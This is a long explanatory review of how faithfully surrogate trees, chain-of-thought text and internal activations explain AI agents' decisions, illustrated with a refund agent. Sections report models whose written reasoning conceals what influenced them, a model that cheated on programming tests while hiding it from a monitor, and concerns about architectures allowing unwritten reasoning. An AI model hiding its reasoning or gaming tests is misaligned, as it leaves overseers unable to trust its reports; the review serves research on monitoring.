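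The researchers shuffled the values of each input and measured the effect to find out what each policy relied on. The network relied mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded, while the tree relied mainly on which busbar each piece of equipment was connected to. This test can mislead when inputs are correlated, as they probably are here, because switching equipment changes the load on the lines. But if the finding is right, an engineer who used the tree to explain the network would attribute a switching action to the busbar connections when the network had responded to an overloaded line.

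The tree also controlled the grid better than the network did, keeping it running for the full three simulated weeks in 59 of 100 runs, against the network's 37. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that this is partly because the network still chose somewhat at random, while the tree always picks the same action in the same state. If the tree ran the grid, its busbar tests would be the real reasons for its actions, even if the network had relied on something else.

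*The Shadow Price of Intelligence* (2026) also proposes a tree as the working rule. It calculates when a language-model service should lower the quality of its answers to cope with demand, then fits a tree to the solution because the full solution would be hard to implement.

### What a high agreement rate leaves out

Suppose a surrogate matches a network on 97 per cent of steps and its errors are independent. The chance that it matches throughout an episode of 200 steps is

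0.97²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.002

or about 0.2 per cent, and the average episode contains six mismatches. For half of all episodes to match throughout, the agreement per step would have to be about 99.7 per cent. Real errors tend to cluster, so more episodes may match than this calculation suggests. But an auditor who uses the tree to explain a whole run should expect it to be wrong somewhere.

For a single disputed payment, the auditor can check whether the tree and the network chose the same action, but even if they did, their reasons may differ. Suppose the shop's software marks a ticket "urgent" exactly when it contains a threat. For orders more than 30 days old, the network pays 80 dollars if there is a threat and does not use the mark. A tree trained on these tickets would be equally accurate using the threat or the mark, and happens to use the mark.

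| Threat | Marked urgent | In the shop's records? | Network pays | Tree predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 80 | 80 |
| No | No | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | No | Never | 80 | 0 |
| No | Yes | Never | 0 | 80 |

The tree's fidelity is 100 per cent on every ticket the shop has ever received. It also predicts correctly what happens if a customer leaves out the threat, because the mark then disappears too. But for a ticket with a threat, the network gives

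P(A = 80 | do(urgent = no)) = 1

while the tree predicts 0. A shop that trusted the tree might stop marking tickets as urgent to prevent these refunds, and the network would keep paying them. More tickets of the same kind would not reveal the error. Someone would have to run the network on tickets in which the threat and the mark come apart.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) proved in *How do I fool you?* that an explanation with perfect fidelity can still mislead in this way. They also built a bail decision model that used race and gender, and an explanation that replaced these with more acceptable factors, such as earlier jail terms and missed court dates. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model if they saw the explanation instead of the model itself.

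A surrogate that matched the policy on every possible input would predict all such changes correctly, but it could still misrepresent the steps between input and action. *MoËT* (Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent in a square grid that should go left below the diagonal and right above it. An ordinary tree tests one coordinate at a time, so it approximates the diagonal with a staircase, which takes 9 nodes for a grid of 5 by 5 squares and 21 for one of 10 by 10. The tree chooses the right action in every square, but the staircase comes from the tree's format and need not correspond to anything in the policy it copies.

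Fidelity also depends on the inputs used to measure it. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted linear formulas, which are even simpler than trees, to the outputs of neural networks. One network, trained only on middle-income areas, predicted house prices. The formula reproduced about 65 per cent of the variation in the network's predictions for such areas, but only 29 per cent for the poorest tenth of areas.

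A surrogate with high fidelity can also be a poor replacement for the network. In Eshbaugh's test on medical costs, a formula reproduced 92 per cent of the variation in the network's predictions, but it accounted for only 67 per cent of the variation in the actual costs, compared with 87 per cent for the network. A linear formula fitted directly to the costs accounted for 78 per cent, so copying the network produced a worse formula. The power-grid tree agreed with its network much less often but outperformed it.

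### Verifying drones through their surrogates

In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (June 2026), Farooq and Iqbal used trees to check networks that still choose the drones' actions. In their main simulation, five drones exchange coded messages while looking for three targets on a grid. The researchers distilled each drone's network into a tree with about 1,800 tests. The trees matched the networks' choices in 97.9 per cent of new cases, but this depended on inputs the researchers had designed, such as the distance to the nearest target. With the drones' raw observations, agreement was 78.2 per cent.

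Farooq and Iqbal then translated the trees into a probabilistic model and calculated how likely various events were. The model met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five on safety. The probability of a collision was 0.3 per cent, below the limit of 1 per cent. In one of the two failures, the team captured all the targets within 200 steps in only 43.8 per cent of cases, short of the required 50 per cent.

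These results apply to a simplified version of the trees. In the model, a drone sometimes departs at random from its tree's choice, and the model considers the drones two at a time, with the others following movement statistics from 1,000 earlier runs. To connect the results to the networks, Farooq and Iqbal derived a worst-case bound from the 2.1 per cent disagreement rate:

P(collision, network) ≤ 0.003 + 200 × 0.021 ≈ 4.2

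They acknowledge that the bound rules nothing out, since no probability can exceed 1. They therefore simulated the networks themselves for 10,000 episodes and found collisions in 0.2 per cent of them. The other safety figures they compared differed from the model's by at most 0.6 percentage points, while the rate of capturing all the targets differed by 4.4 points. Only 7 per cent of the disagreements between trees and networks occurred near another drone, which may be why the collision figures are so similar.

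The simulations are good evidence that drones controlled by the networks rarely collide in this setting, but the trees add nothing to that evidence. If the trees controlled the drones instead, disagreements between tree and network would no longer matter, but the simplifications in the model would still matter.

### Written explanations based on a surrogate

Surrogate trees can also help produce explanations in ordinary language. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) distilled an agent's observed behaviour into a tree and gave the path for the current state to a language model, which put it into words. In one task, an engineer robot clears rubble while a medic robot treats victims. Some agents explored every room before clearing anything. In states where exploring and rescuing called for the same next move, GPT-4 identified the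 exploring strategy in 90 per cent of cases when it was given the tree's path. When it was given examples of the agent's behaviour instead, it never did, because it assumed the agent was trying to rescue someone.

In a study with 29 participants, these explanations also helped people predict the agent's next move. The odds of a correct prediction were about four times as high as with no explanation, and not significantly different from the odds with a human expert's explanation. But participants did not reliably notice false statements. Some preferred explanations they knew did not fit the agent's strategy, because those explanations could be true of another agent.

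The agents in the accuracy tests followed hand-written rules, so the researchers knew the right answers and the scores are meaningful. But the tests don't show how well the method works for a neural network whose reasons nobody knows. Zhang, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees an explanation will match the agent's actual process. They argue that it only needs to be faithful enough to be useful, much as people predict what a pet will do from a rough idea of its mind.

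### Training the acting tree directly

SYMPOL, introduced in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024), trains a decision tree directly by reinforcement learning instead of distilling it from a neural network. The tree's tests are strictly yes-or-no whenever it acts. Because such tests make the tree's output change in jumps, SYMPOL treats them as gradual, but only to calculate how to adjust them. A neural network estimates future rewards during training but never chooses an action.

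The table compares average rewards, where higher is better. The distilled trees come from a simplified version of VIPER that the researchers say performs about as well as the original when trees are small.

| Task | SYMPOL | Distilled tree | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 500 | 476 | 500 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | −323 | −854 | −191 |
| Landing a spacecraft | −57 | −150 | 241 |
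| Driving up a steep hill | 94 | 96 | 95 |
| Crossing a room with lava | 0.953 | 0.799 | 0.760 |

SYMPOL's trees averaged about 50 nodes, compared with about 292 for the distilled trees in the table. But SYMPOL performed far worse than the network at landing the spacecraft, so letting a small tree choose the actions can greatly reduce performance.

Marton and colleagues found a flaw in one SYMPOL agent by reading its decision tree. The agent had to cross a room to a goal while avoiding lava, and it succeeded every time, but its tree contained no test for where the goal was. It had learned to follow the wall and not to step into lava, which was enough because the goal was always in the same corner. The researchers could tell from the tree that the agent would fail if the goal moved, and when they moved the goal and the lava, it got stuck. After they retrained it with random positions, the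 new tree included tests for the goal, and the agent solved the changed rooms. Networks trained on the original room failed in the same way, but finding that out required testing them in a different room.

### Should anyone explain a black box afterwards?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that engineers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. If an explanation model matched the original perfectly, nobody would need the original. If it matches 90 per cent of the time, its explanations are wrong 10 per cent of the time, and a user who can't tell which ones are wrong can't trust any of them. Engineers also have two models to troubleshoot when something goes wrong.

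Rudin adds that even a surrogate with nearly identical outputs may use different inputs. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, found that the fitted model depended on race and accused COMPAS of depending on it too. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not use race, and that the fitted model did so because race is correlated with age and criminal history. If so, ProPublica's model was misleading in the opposite way to Lakkaraju and Bastani's explanation, which hid a model's use of race. Rudin would call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

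The proposal depends on interpretable models being good enough. Rudin reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. She argues that simple models often match complex ones when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised fields. The results for agents are mixed. Small trees balance poles as well as neural networks do, but SYMPOL's tree lands a spacecraft badly. The tree that Bastani and colleagues distilled for a running robot had 9,757 nodes, too many for anyone to read.

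*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) cites harsher criticisms of surrogates, namely that they are "fool's gold" and merely rationalise a system's outputs. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, replies that science often gains understanding from approximations. Oh considers an imperfect explanation legitimate if its users acknowledge its limits and test it, for instance by deriving a hypothesis that an experiment could refute. Oh is defending the use of such explanations in scientific research, where the aim is to learn about nature from a model that predicts it well.

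Oh and Jin (2026) later identified a limit to that defence in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly accurate model describes only the model, because a model can predict an outcome without working the way nature does. This limit matters less to an auditor, who is investigating the agent itself. But the auditor relies even more on the explanation being faithful to the agent, and Rudin disputes that faithfulness.

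Oh's idea of a testable hypothesis does carry over to audits if the auditor can run the network. The tree in the refund example suggests that the "urgent" mark caused the payment. The auditor can remove the mark, leave the threat in place and run the network again. The network still pays 80 dollars, so the tree's explanation is wrong, and the auditor can test the threat next by removing it.

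## Does a language model's written reasoning cause its actions?

A language model's chain of thought is the text it writes as reasoning before it answers or acts. Unlike a distilled tree, which explains a network from outside, this text comes from the same network that chooses the action. The refund agent might write, "The lamp arrived broken. The order is 12 days old, so the 30-day rule allows a refund. Pay 80," and then call the payment tool. Because the agent writes this text before it pays, the text can help cause the payment, which an explanation written afterwards cannot do.

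It need not be the only cause. A language model writes one token at a time and computes each token from all the text so far. When the agent fills in the amount, that text includes its reasoning, but also the ticket, the order and the rule. Let X be this prompt, C the reasoning and A the payment, with the U terms as random draws:

C = g(X, U₁)
A = h(X, C, U₂)

```
X -----> C -----> A
|                 ^
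+-----------------+
```

The written reasoning is a mediator between the prompt and the action, but the network's design always provides a second path through which the prompt can affect the action directly. The earlier refund diagram might not have had such a path. The share of the prompt's influence that bypasses the reasoning varies.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) uses the same diagram and defines three properties of written reasoning. The reasoning is sufficient if it determines the answer, complete if it includes everything in the prompt that affects the answer, and necessary if changing it changes the answer. The agent's three sentences are sufficient for a payment of 80. They are incomplete if the customer's threat also affected the payment, and unnecessary if the agent would have paid 80 whatever it had written.

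### Editing the reasoning, or the prompt

Researchers use four basic interventions:

| Intervention | Example with the refund agent | What they look for |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the reasoning short | Stop after "The lamp arrived broken" and demand a payment | Does the payment change? |
| Insert an error | Change "12 days" to "45 days" and let the agent continue | Does the agent now refuse? |
| Overwrite a step | Replace "Pay 80" with "Pay nothing" | Does the payment follow the new text? |
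| Plant a hint | Add a threat to the ticket | If the payment changes, does the reasoning mention the threat? |

Cutting or editing a model's written reasoning tests whether the reasoning affects the action, and planting a hint in the prompt tests whether the reasoning mentions what affected the action. Reasoning used as an audit record has to pass both tests, since it could cause an agent to make a payment without mentioning the threat that influenced the decision.

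The early results were discouraging. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues biased models towards particular answers and found that the models justified those answers without mentioning the bias. The same year Lanham and colleagues tested Claude models by truncating their reasoning, paraphrasing it and adding mistakes, as *Lie to Me* (2026) recounts. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) introduced work by Chen and colleagues, who gave reasoning models hints to the answers. When the models used a hint, the rate at which their reasoning revealed it was often below 20 per cent.

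Newer models vary widely in how faithful their written reasoning is. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a test of 12 open-weight models in which the share of faithful reasoning ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. A model's training method predicted its score better than its size did.

### When an error reaches the answer

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) inserted errors into written reasoning on a large scale. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The table shows how often the model then gave a wrong answer.

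| Task | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| Subject knowledge | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| Hard reasoning | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

The models usually reached the right answer despite the error on easy questions, but followed the error more often on hard ones. Difficulty mattered much more than the kind of error. When the error was a changed number, Gemma went wrong in 3.9 per cent of runs on school maths and 64.5 per cent on longer arithmetic. The DeepSeek model, which had been trained in reasoning, was much less likely to follow errors. Jia and Mu think this training taught it to check its own steps.

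The figures for hard reasoning are probably too high. When people labelled a random sample of Gemma's runs, they attributed a wrong answer to the planted error in 24 per cent of the hard-reasoning cases, compared with 44 per cent under the automatic labels. The human labels still showed the same trend, with 15 per cent for subject knowledge and none for school maths. All three models are also far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

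When someone inserts an error into an agent's reasoning, a correct action is harder to interpret than an incorrect one. If the refund agent still pays after the false age "45 days" is written into its reasoning, it may have ignored the text, or it may have read it, checked the order and corrected the age. When Jia and Mu asked a language model to distinguish such cases, the share it classed as ignoring the error ranged from 4 to 89 per cent, depending on how they worded its instructions.

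### Project Ariadne

That ambiguity also affects Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, which audits an agent based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The audit has four steps:

1. The agent answers a question, and the system records its reasoning as a series of steps.
2. A second model rewrites the first step to contradict the original.
3. The agent continues from the altered step, writing new later steps and a new answer.
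4. A judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scores the similarity S between the old answer a and the new answer a* from 0 to 1.

The sensitivity of the answer to the reasoning is

φ = 1 − S(a, a*)

If the answers are similar enough despite a substantial contradiction, the audit counts a violation.

| Questions | Average φ | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.062 | 92% |
| Science | 0.030 | 96% |
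| Maths | 0.329 | 20% |

In one run, the altered reasoning step denied that humans cause global warming, but the agent's final answer was still almost identical to the original (similarity 0.97). Khanzadeh concludes that on factual questions, the agent relies on existing knowledge and its reasoning is a justification added afterwards.

The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The set-up describes 500 questions, but the discussion covers 30 traces, 76.7 per cent of which had violations. The rates in the table can't come from 30 traces, because a rate of 96 per cent in one category requires at least 23 traces and a rate of 92 per cent in another requires at least 12, for a total of at least 35. Khanzadeh also reports that the agent often noticed the contradiction and returned to its original view. The audit scores this as unfaithful, although the written correction may have caused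 the answer.

The maths result also seems at odds with Jia and Mu's, since errors in school maths mostly did not affect their models. The two studies used different models, questions and edits, so neither shows that reasoning about maths is reliable in general.

### Reasoning that carries an influence without naming it

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that a model's written reasoning can be unfaithful even on questions the model can't answer without writing. Unfaithful reasoning is therefore not always a justification for an answer the model had already reached.

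In their main example, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, diagnoses thyroid conditions from 22 facts about a patient. The researchers kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1 per cent chance of giving the right diagnosis without reasoning. They then removed one fact at a time and sampled at least a thousand answers with and without it. If p₁ is the rate of correct answers with the fact and p₀ the rate without it, the fact must have influenced at least this share of the correct answers:

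R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Suppose the refund agent refunds 80 per cent of late orders when the customer makes a threat, and 60 per cent when the same customer does not. Then R = (0.8 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.25, so the threat influenced at least a quarter of the refunds to customers who made one. If the threat appears as a factor in the written reasoning for only 1 per cent of those refunds, the reasoning reveals the threat's influence in at most one twenty-fifth of the refunds it affected.

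In the thyroid cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 per cent of the correct answers, and a field labelled "query on thyroxine" at least 24 per cent. The reasoning almost never presented either as a factor.

The researchers next tested whether the influence passed through the written reasoning or bypassed it. They took reasoning that the model had written from a prompt that omitted the patient's sex, and found the point at which it had settled on a diagnosis. They then added the sex to the prompt and held the reasoning fixed, which measures the direct effect, as in Pearl's hiring example. The answer moved by only about 7 per cent of the total effect, and by about 14 per cent for the thyroxine field. Most of the influence had therefore passed through the written reasoning.

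This result suggests that closing the side path would not solve the problem. Nearly all of the two facts' effect passed through the written reasoning, yet the reasoning never mentioned them. The facts seem to have slightly influenced many steps in the text, much as the customer's threat affected the module's damage score without being visible in it.

Bürger and colleagues tested models of up to 31 billion parameters on harmless tasks. Their method applies to sets of answers, so it can't establish whether the patient's sex influenced one diagnosis. An auditor examining a single disputed refund would face the same limit. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, looked inside five models and found a similar gap, in that some of the internal concepts that affected an answer did not appear in the reasoning.

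### A leading model

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports similar tests on one of the strongest public models. In some, OpenAI made a controlled change to the agent's situation, such as adding a hint, and a second model tried to infer from the agent's reasoning whether the change had influenced the agent's answer. In others, the second model looked for the steps the agent had taken or for signs of misconduct.

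Across the tests, Astra's reasoning revealed less than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's at most reasoning lengths. Most of the difference was because Astra wrote less, and sometimes nothing or almost nothing. But in two sets of tests, one on destructive actions and one on health questions that included a patient's opinion, the gap remained even when the reasoning was long. The planted change shifted Astra's answers, while its reasoning gave a rationale that looked independent of the change. In the health questions, Astra's final answers cited the change more often than Sol's did, so someone who read only the reasoning would have missed that evidence.

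In the same tests, a monitor that could read the reasoning did substantially better than one that saw only actions and final answers, which is a reason to keep the reasoning.

### From a scene to a steering decision

Most of these experiments score answers to questions. Foutter and colleagues studied a system that acts, by planning a car's path from camera images. It writes its reasoning in a fixed order:

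camera image → scene description → justification → manoeuvre → trajectory

Foutter and colleagues call a model mechanistically faithful if it passes their "turn right" test, in which overwriting the reasoning must redirect the car. They considered this impractical to train for directly, so they used behavioural faithfulness, which requires only that the stages agree. They checked five pairs of stages, including the trajectory against the stated manoeuvre and the trajectory against the justification.

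They trained a critic, Pinocchio, to detect disagreements and rewarded the driving model for avoiding them. They trained on scenes from the United States and tested on about 20,000 scenes in Germany.

| What the training rewarded | Trajectory error (lower is better) | Traces that passed all five checks |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating recorded examples | 6.12 | 27.7% |
| Accurate trajectories | 4.17 | 43.4% |
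| Reasoning that matches an expert's | 4.28 | 57.5% |
| Accuracy, plus consistency as Pinocchio judged it | 4.32 | 61.4% |

Consistency improved a good deal, while accuracy fell slightly. But Google's Gemini model supplied the labels that trained Pinocchio and also judged the final traces, so part of the gain may reflect Gemini's biases. On 100 traces, Gemini's judgments matched the majority of human judges' in 87 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the pair.

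Foutter and colleagues also painted hazards, such as a falling cyclist, into 66 scenes. Their model planned a trajectory that dealt properly with the hazard in 31.8 per cent of the scenes and wrote reasoning that did so in 18.2 per cent, but it did both, for the same reason, in only 7.6 per cent. The figure for Alpamayo-1.5, an existing driving model, was 4.6 per cent, but with so few scenes the difference is only about five successes against three. One of the comparison models wrote that it should slow down for the cyclist, and then planned to speed up.

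The hazard test edits only the image, not the written reasoning, so a model could pass even if its text and its steering responded to the cyclist independently. A disagreement between the two is still good evidence that the reasoning is unfaithful.

### Can an auditor use the text?

Some researchers conclude that written reasoning should not count as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) challenges the assumption that chain of thought is a way to interpret the model. It estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought treated it this way, including 17 of 27 papers on autonomous systems. The objection is especially important in audits, because a reader can't tell from the text alone whether the action was decided by computation that bypassed the written reasoning.

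Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, are more hopeful, though they call the opportunity "fragile". They argue from the design of the Transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, which produces each token by passing information up through a fixed stack of layers. A result from the top of the stack can return to the bottom only as a written token, so a calculation that needs more successive steps than the stack can perform must pass through the text. Nwadike and colleagues add that a single pass through the layers does poorly at any search in which each step depends on the last and the number of steps isn't known in advance.

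Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, made this limit measurable. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of basic operations that a model can perform between one readable point and the next. For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, they calculated that it is at most

11,322 + 20 log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations, so a longer prompt barely increases what the model can work out unseen. Still, a chain of over 11,000 operations leaves room for a good deal of unwritten computation, and the formula gives an upper limit, not the amount a model really uses.

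In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, regards a model's written reasoning as a scratchpad for work the model can't do without writing it out, though it accepts that nobody should take the text at face value. METR gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. According to its *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025), when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect that the model had used it.

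METR's finding is compatible with that of Bürger and colleagues. METR's models needed to write to process the clue itself. The thyroid model needed to write to reach a diagnosis, but the patient's sex could influence that writing without the model discussing it. Bürger and colleagues suggest that written reasoning becomes a reliable guide to a factor's influence once the model must spend many consecutive steps on that factor, but they have not tested this.

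If they are right, an auditor should trust the refund agent's reasoning more about how it calculated a refund than about whether a customer's threat influenced it. Working out a refund for a dozen part-returned orders in three currencies takes many steps, so the text would probably show how the agent got its total. A threat requires no calculation, so it could influence the decision directly, or change how the agent interprets the shop's rule, without appearing in the text. If the reasoning includes "pay, or the customer will post a bad review", the shop has a strong lead to follow up, but the threat may have mattered even if the reasoning doesn't mention it.

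### What training does to the text

How much the reasoning reveals also depends on training, which normally rewards the answer, not how useful the reasoning is to an auditor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to reason more briefly. Its average score for complete and legible reasoning on a set of science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4.

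They then trained it to increase

I(O; C | X)

which is how much the reasoning C reduces uncertainty about the output O for someone who already knows the prompt X. This recovered 56 per cent of the lost score and kept 80 per cent of the saving in length. In a harder case, a smaller model had learned to cheat on programming tests while hiding it from a monitor. The monitor caught 1.4 per cent of the cheating before the new training and 37.4 per cent after it, while false alarms rose only from 2.9 to 3.9 per cent.

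Text can score well on the measure by predicting the output, even if it doesn't cause it. Anwar and colleagues also point out that the training may lead the model either to reveal the strategy it was already using or to switch to one that is easier to describe. Either result would help a shop that is about to deploy a refund agent, but the trained agent's clearer reasoning is not evidence of why the agent made a payment before the training.

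### Reasoning without words

The argument that hard tasks force a model to write out its reasoning depends on the model's design, and designs are changing. Fortune (2026) reported in September that part of GPT-6 Astra uses "recurrent depth", which means the model repeats some of its layers before it writes the next token. Safety researchers worried that the model would do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

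According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki replied that Astra's hidden serial depth is not substantially larger than GPT-4's. Raschka, who writes about language model design, notes that repeating layers adds unwritten computation, as enlarging a model does, but does not in itself suppress the written reasoning. OpenAI attributes the fall in what Astra's reasoning reveals mostly to shorter text, but has not shown how much of that, if any, comes from the repeated layers.

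Other designs would allow more hidden reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that the limit on hidden steps grows only with the logarithm of the text's length in an ordinary Transformer, but in proportion to the length in a network that carries an internal state from each token to the next. Some researchers have also proposed feeding the network's internal state back in as its next input, instead of words. If nobody could read those states, the refund agent could work through a long calculation between the ticket and the payment without writing anything an auditor could read, cut short or overwrite. The auditor would have to find the order's age among the network's internal numbers and change it there.

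## Can the network's internal computation serve as the trace?

A neural network turns its input into an action through a series of layers, and anyone who has its weights can record or overwrite the numbers passed between layers. An auditor can therefore test what one of these numbers does even if the agent has written nothing about it.

The basic technique is activation patching, which copies an internal value from one run into another. Suppose the refund agent pays 80 dollars for a 12-day-old order and nothing for a 45-day-old one, and the two inputs are otherwise identical. The auditor takes three steps:

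1. Run the network on the 45-day-old order and save its activations.
2. Run it on the 12-day-old order, but overwrite the activation at one chosen place with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers run and see what the agent pays.

If the payment falls to zero, the value at that place carries information about the order's age that affects the decision. If the payment stays at 80, the place may be irrelevant, or another part of the network may supply the same information. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes the technique as measuring how the output would have changed if a component had processed a different input. The choice of inputs matters because, if the second order also came from another customer, the patch would carry that difference too. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) adds that results depend on how large a part of the network the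 researcher patches and how they measure the effect.

### Testing a refund rule against a network

A successful patch shows that a value affects the network's output, but not what the value represents. Researchers test what it represents by comparing the network with a small, human-readable causal model. They use Geiger, Harding and Icard's condition for causal abstraction, which requires matching interventions on the two models to have matching effects.

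Suppose the shop also refunds late deliveries if the amount is under a limit. A small network has learned this rule and pays when two internal units are both on. The auditor guesses that unit 1 stands for "late" and unit 2 for "under the limit". In fact, unit 1 comes on only if the delivery was late and the amount is under the limit.

| Late? | Under the limit? | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Network pays? |
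|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | On | On | Yes |
| Yes | No | Off | Off | No |
| No | Yes | Off | On | No |
| No | No | Off | Off | No |

The network is right in all four cases, so ordinary testing can't reveal the auditor's mistake. An interchange intervention can, because it makes the same swap in the rule and in the network. For example, the auditor can copy the "late" value from a late order over the limit into an on-time order under the limit. The rule then pays, because the order is now late and under the limit. In the network, the swap copies unit 1, which was off for the late order, so the network doesn't pay.

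Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the two models give the same result. With four orders to copy from, four to copy into and two variables, there are 32 possible swaps, and the models agree on 28:

accuracy = 28 / 32 = 87.5%

According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the rule is an exact abstraction of the network at 100 per cent and an approximate one below that. But 87.5 per cent overstates how well the auditor's guess fits, since most swaps should leave the decision unchanged. The network follows the rule in only five of the eight swaps that should change it. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a similar network, which answers all four inputs correctly but scores 81.25 per cent on swaps.

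Large networks usually spread a concept over many units. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which studied the language model Alpaca, therefore matched each variable to a combination of units. The more freedom researchers have in choosing the combination, the less a match proves. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) credits Sutter and colleagues with identifying this problem. Researchers also typically need the complete rule before they can start, and nobody has one for most of an agent's decisions.

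### Finding the steps with attribution graphs

Anthropic's attribution graphs don't require a rule in advance. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build a graph for one prompt and one output token:

1. They train a replacement for the layers that process each token separately. Its units, called features, are mostly inactive, and many respond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas.
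2. They run the original model on the prompt and add error terms for whatever the replacement fails to reproduce. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine the earlier tokens it draws information from.
3. They calculate how strongly each active feature contributes to later features and to the output.
4. They remove the least influential features and group similar ones by hand.

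The replacement model relies heavily on error terms to match the original. Without them, the largest replacement for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only 50 per cent of a set of prompts that excluded the easiest ones. With them, the match is exact, but as with a surrogate of perfect fidelity, this doesn't show that the two models work in the same way. The graph also can't explain an error term, so the trace stops wherever one has a large influence.

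The researchers therefore treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it on the original model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed one path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin" and another directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

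Broader tests gave less clear results. Ameisen and colleagues compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. The graphs predicted the effects of a change reasonably well one layer later, but much less accurately many layers later.

Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those successes captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. One reason is that the graphs treat the attention patterns as fixed and don't explain them. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter next to 1945, but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. A graph of the refund might trace the figure 80 to the order's price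 without showing why the model used the price, which is what the auditor wants to know.

### Building the structure in

Engineers can train a network to have readable structure instead of searching for it after training. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* does this with interchange-intervention training. During training, software copies the value of the unit assigned to "late" from one order to another, makes the same swap in the refund rule, and penalises the network if its result differs from the rule's. In the example, this would push unit 1 to represent only lateness.

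*CAuSE* (2025) says the method guarantees that interventions on the two models will have matching effects. In practice this depends on how well the training works, and complex networks rarely reach perfect accuracy on swaps. The designer also has to supply the rule. A shop that knows its rule could write it as code, so the training is more useful for steps that are hard to program, such as judging from a customer's message whether a delivery was late.

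In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the models' weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit had few connections. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected units, that could do the task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall performance.

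One circuit, with only 12 nodes and 9 connections, closes quoted text with the matching quotation mark. An early layer detects the opening mark and records whether it is single or double. A later layer finds that mark and copies its type to the end of the text. To check their circuits, Gao and colleagues froze every unit outside them at its average activity, and the models could still do the tasks. When they instead froze the units inside the circuits, performance fell sharply.

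Another circuit allowed researchers to predict behaviour nobody had yet observed, which is an important test for an audit. The circuit determines how many brackets should close a nested list, and estimates the depth of nesting by averaging over the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and mislead the model. It did, and long lists also misled ordinary models of similar ability.

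Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the leading models. They interpreted three circuits by hand, and each took one researcher about a day. A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

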